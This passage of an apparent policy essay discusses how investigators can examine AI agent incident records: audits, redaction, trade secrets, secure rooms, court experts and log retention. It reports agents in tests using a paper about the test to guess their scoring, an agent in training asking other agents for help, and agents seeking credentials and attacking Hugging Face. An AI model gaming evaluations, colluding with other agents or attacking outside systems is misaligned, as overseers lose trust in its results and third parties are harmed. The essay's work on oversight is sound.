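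All of this is voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the leading companies have signed an accord at the White House to accept outside auditors but still have considerable control over what those auditors see. Financial ties between auditors and the companies are also a problem. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture for its assessment work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

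Even the broadest of these arrangements would not help the loan applicant. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, so if the lender's agent ran on Claude, METR's researchers could not look up the refusal.

### Personal data, trade secrets and security

An agent's log often contains more personal data than the decision required, because the scaffold may save everything the agent read. The log of one refused loan could contain a credit file, bank statements and a payslip that shows a union subscription. The usual remedy is redaction, where the lender blanks out details or replaces names with codes. This works well for the supervisor's question, since nobody needs the applicant's name to see that no one reviewed the refusal.

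Redaction fails when the sensitive detail is itself the evidence. If the checker misread the employer's tax number on page 3, an investigator has to see that number. The lender can ask the applicant for permission to use their payslips, but it would need a controlled setting to study a hundred other people's misread payslips.

Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and readers can't tell whether those details would help explain the attack. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

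METR partly solves this by stating at the front of its report whether OpenAI removed anything else that was important to the conclusions. Readers who trust METR can then judge the redactions without seeing what was removed. Every redacted record should come with such a statement from someone who has read the original. In disputes between a company and a person in the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling already leaves the decision about trade secrets to an authority or a court.

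Security is sometimes a good reason to delay disclosure, because an exact account of an intrusion could help the next attacker. Agents can learn from publications too. The agents in the ExploitGym tests had read the paper about the test and used it to guess how OpenAI would score them. But a company can often publish once it has fixed the fault. Hugging Face published an account of the attack that included lines of code about two weeks after shutting the agents out, while OpenAI's later report contained none, according to Forlini.

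Outsiders who hold a company's secrets also become targets for attackers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents are still a reason to let investigators read files on the company's equipment instead of sending them copies.

### Secure rooms and court-appointed experts

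A secure room, or an equivalent locked-down computer, lets an investigator read everything but take away only approved notes. It limits leaks without removing evidence, so it is better than redaction for complicated questions. The main drawback is that investigators have limited time with the evidence. METR's researchers did not have time to properly read the results of several searches they ran across all the transcripts. They later added a detail about which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face credentials, but could not confirm it because they were no longer on site. Investigators should be able to return and check their draft against the evidence before they publish.

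Nobody outside the room can repeat the analysis either. A supervisor could send a second team to recheck a few findings, but a journalist or an applicant has to rely on the first team's word.

In a lawsuit, the court can appoint an expert to look at material that one side wants to keep secret. In the loan case, the expert could study the fraud checker's rules, run it on the payslips, and tell the judge whether it had worked properly. The fraud-checking company would not have to show its rules to the applicant, who might have forged the payslips.

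The applicant would then have to argue against a conclusion without seeing what it rests on. It helps if both sides can question the expert, as they can in US federal courts, and if the applicant's lawyer can see the material under a duty of secrecy. The expert will also normally answer only the questions the court asks. If the judge asks only whether the checker followed its rules, bad rules may go unnoticed. The applicant should therefore have a say in the expert's instructions.

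### Deleting records without losing the evidence

A lender that handles payslips may reasonably want a zero-retention contract, under which its model's provider stores neither the inputs nor the outputs, because records that aren't kept can't leak. But unless the lender keeps its own copy, an investigator will have no records to examine, whatever level of access they are given.

Ezell and colleagues favour a less drastic approach, with a default retention period and a hold on deletion after an incident. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a minimum period of six months. When the lender places a hold, it should ask the fraud-checking company and the model's provider to do the same that day. It should also set a date to review each hold, or the held records will gradually become a permanent archive.

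A hold preserves only the records that still exist when someone notices the problem. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 69 days after an agent in training had left the first note asking others for help. OpenAI still had records of that note, but a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost them and might have concluded that the trouble started in late June. A lender could set its default retention period by checking how many weeks usually pass between a loan refusal and a complaint.

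Preserving a record doesn't give outsiders access to it. OpenAI says it kept the storage from the server it took offline on 5 July, but METR's researchers saw only one transcript from before the replacement. After a serious incident, a company should give its regulator a list of everything it has preserved, so that the regulator knows what to ask for.
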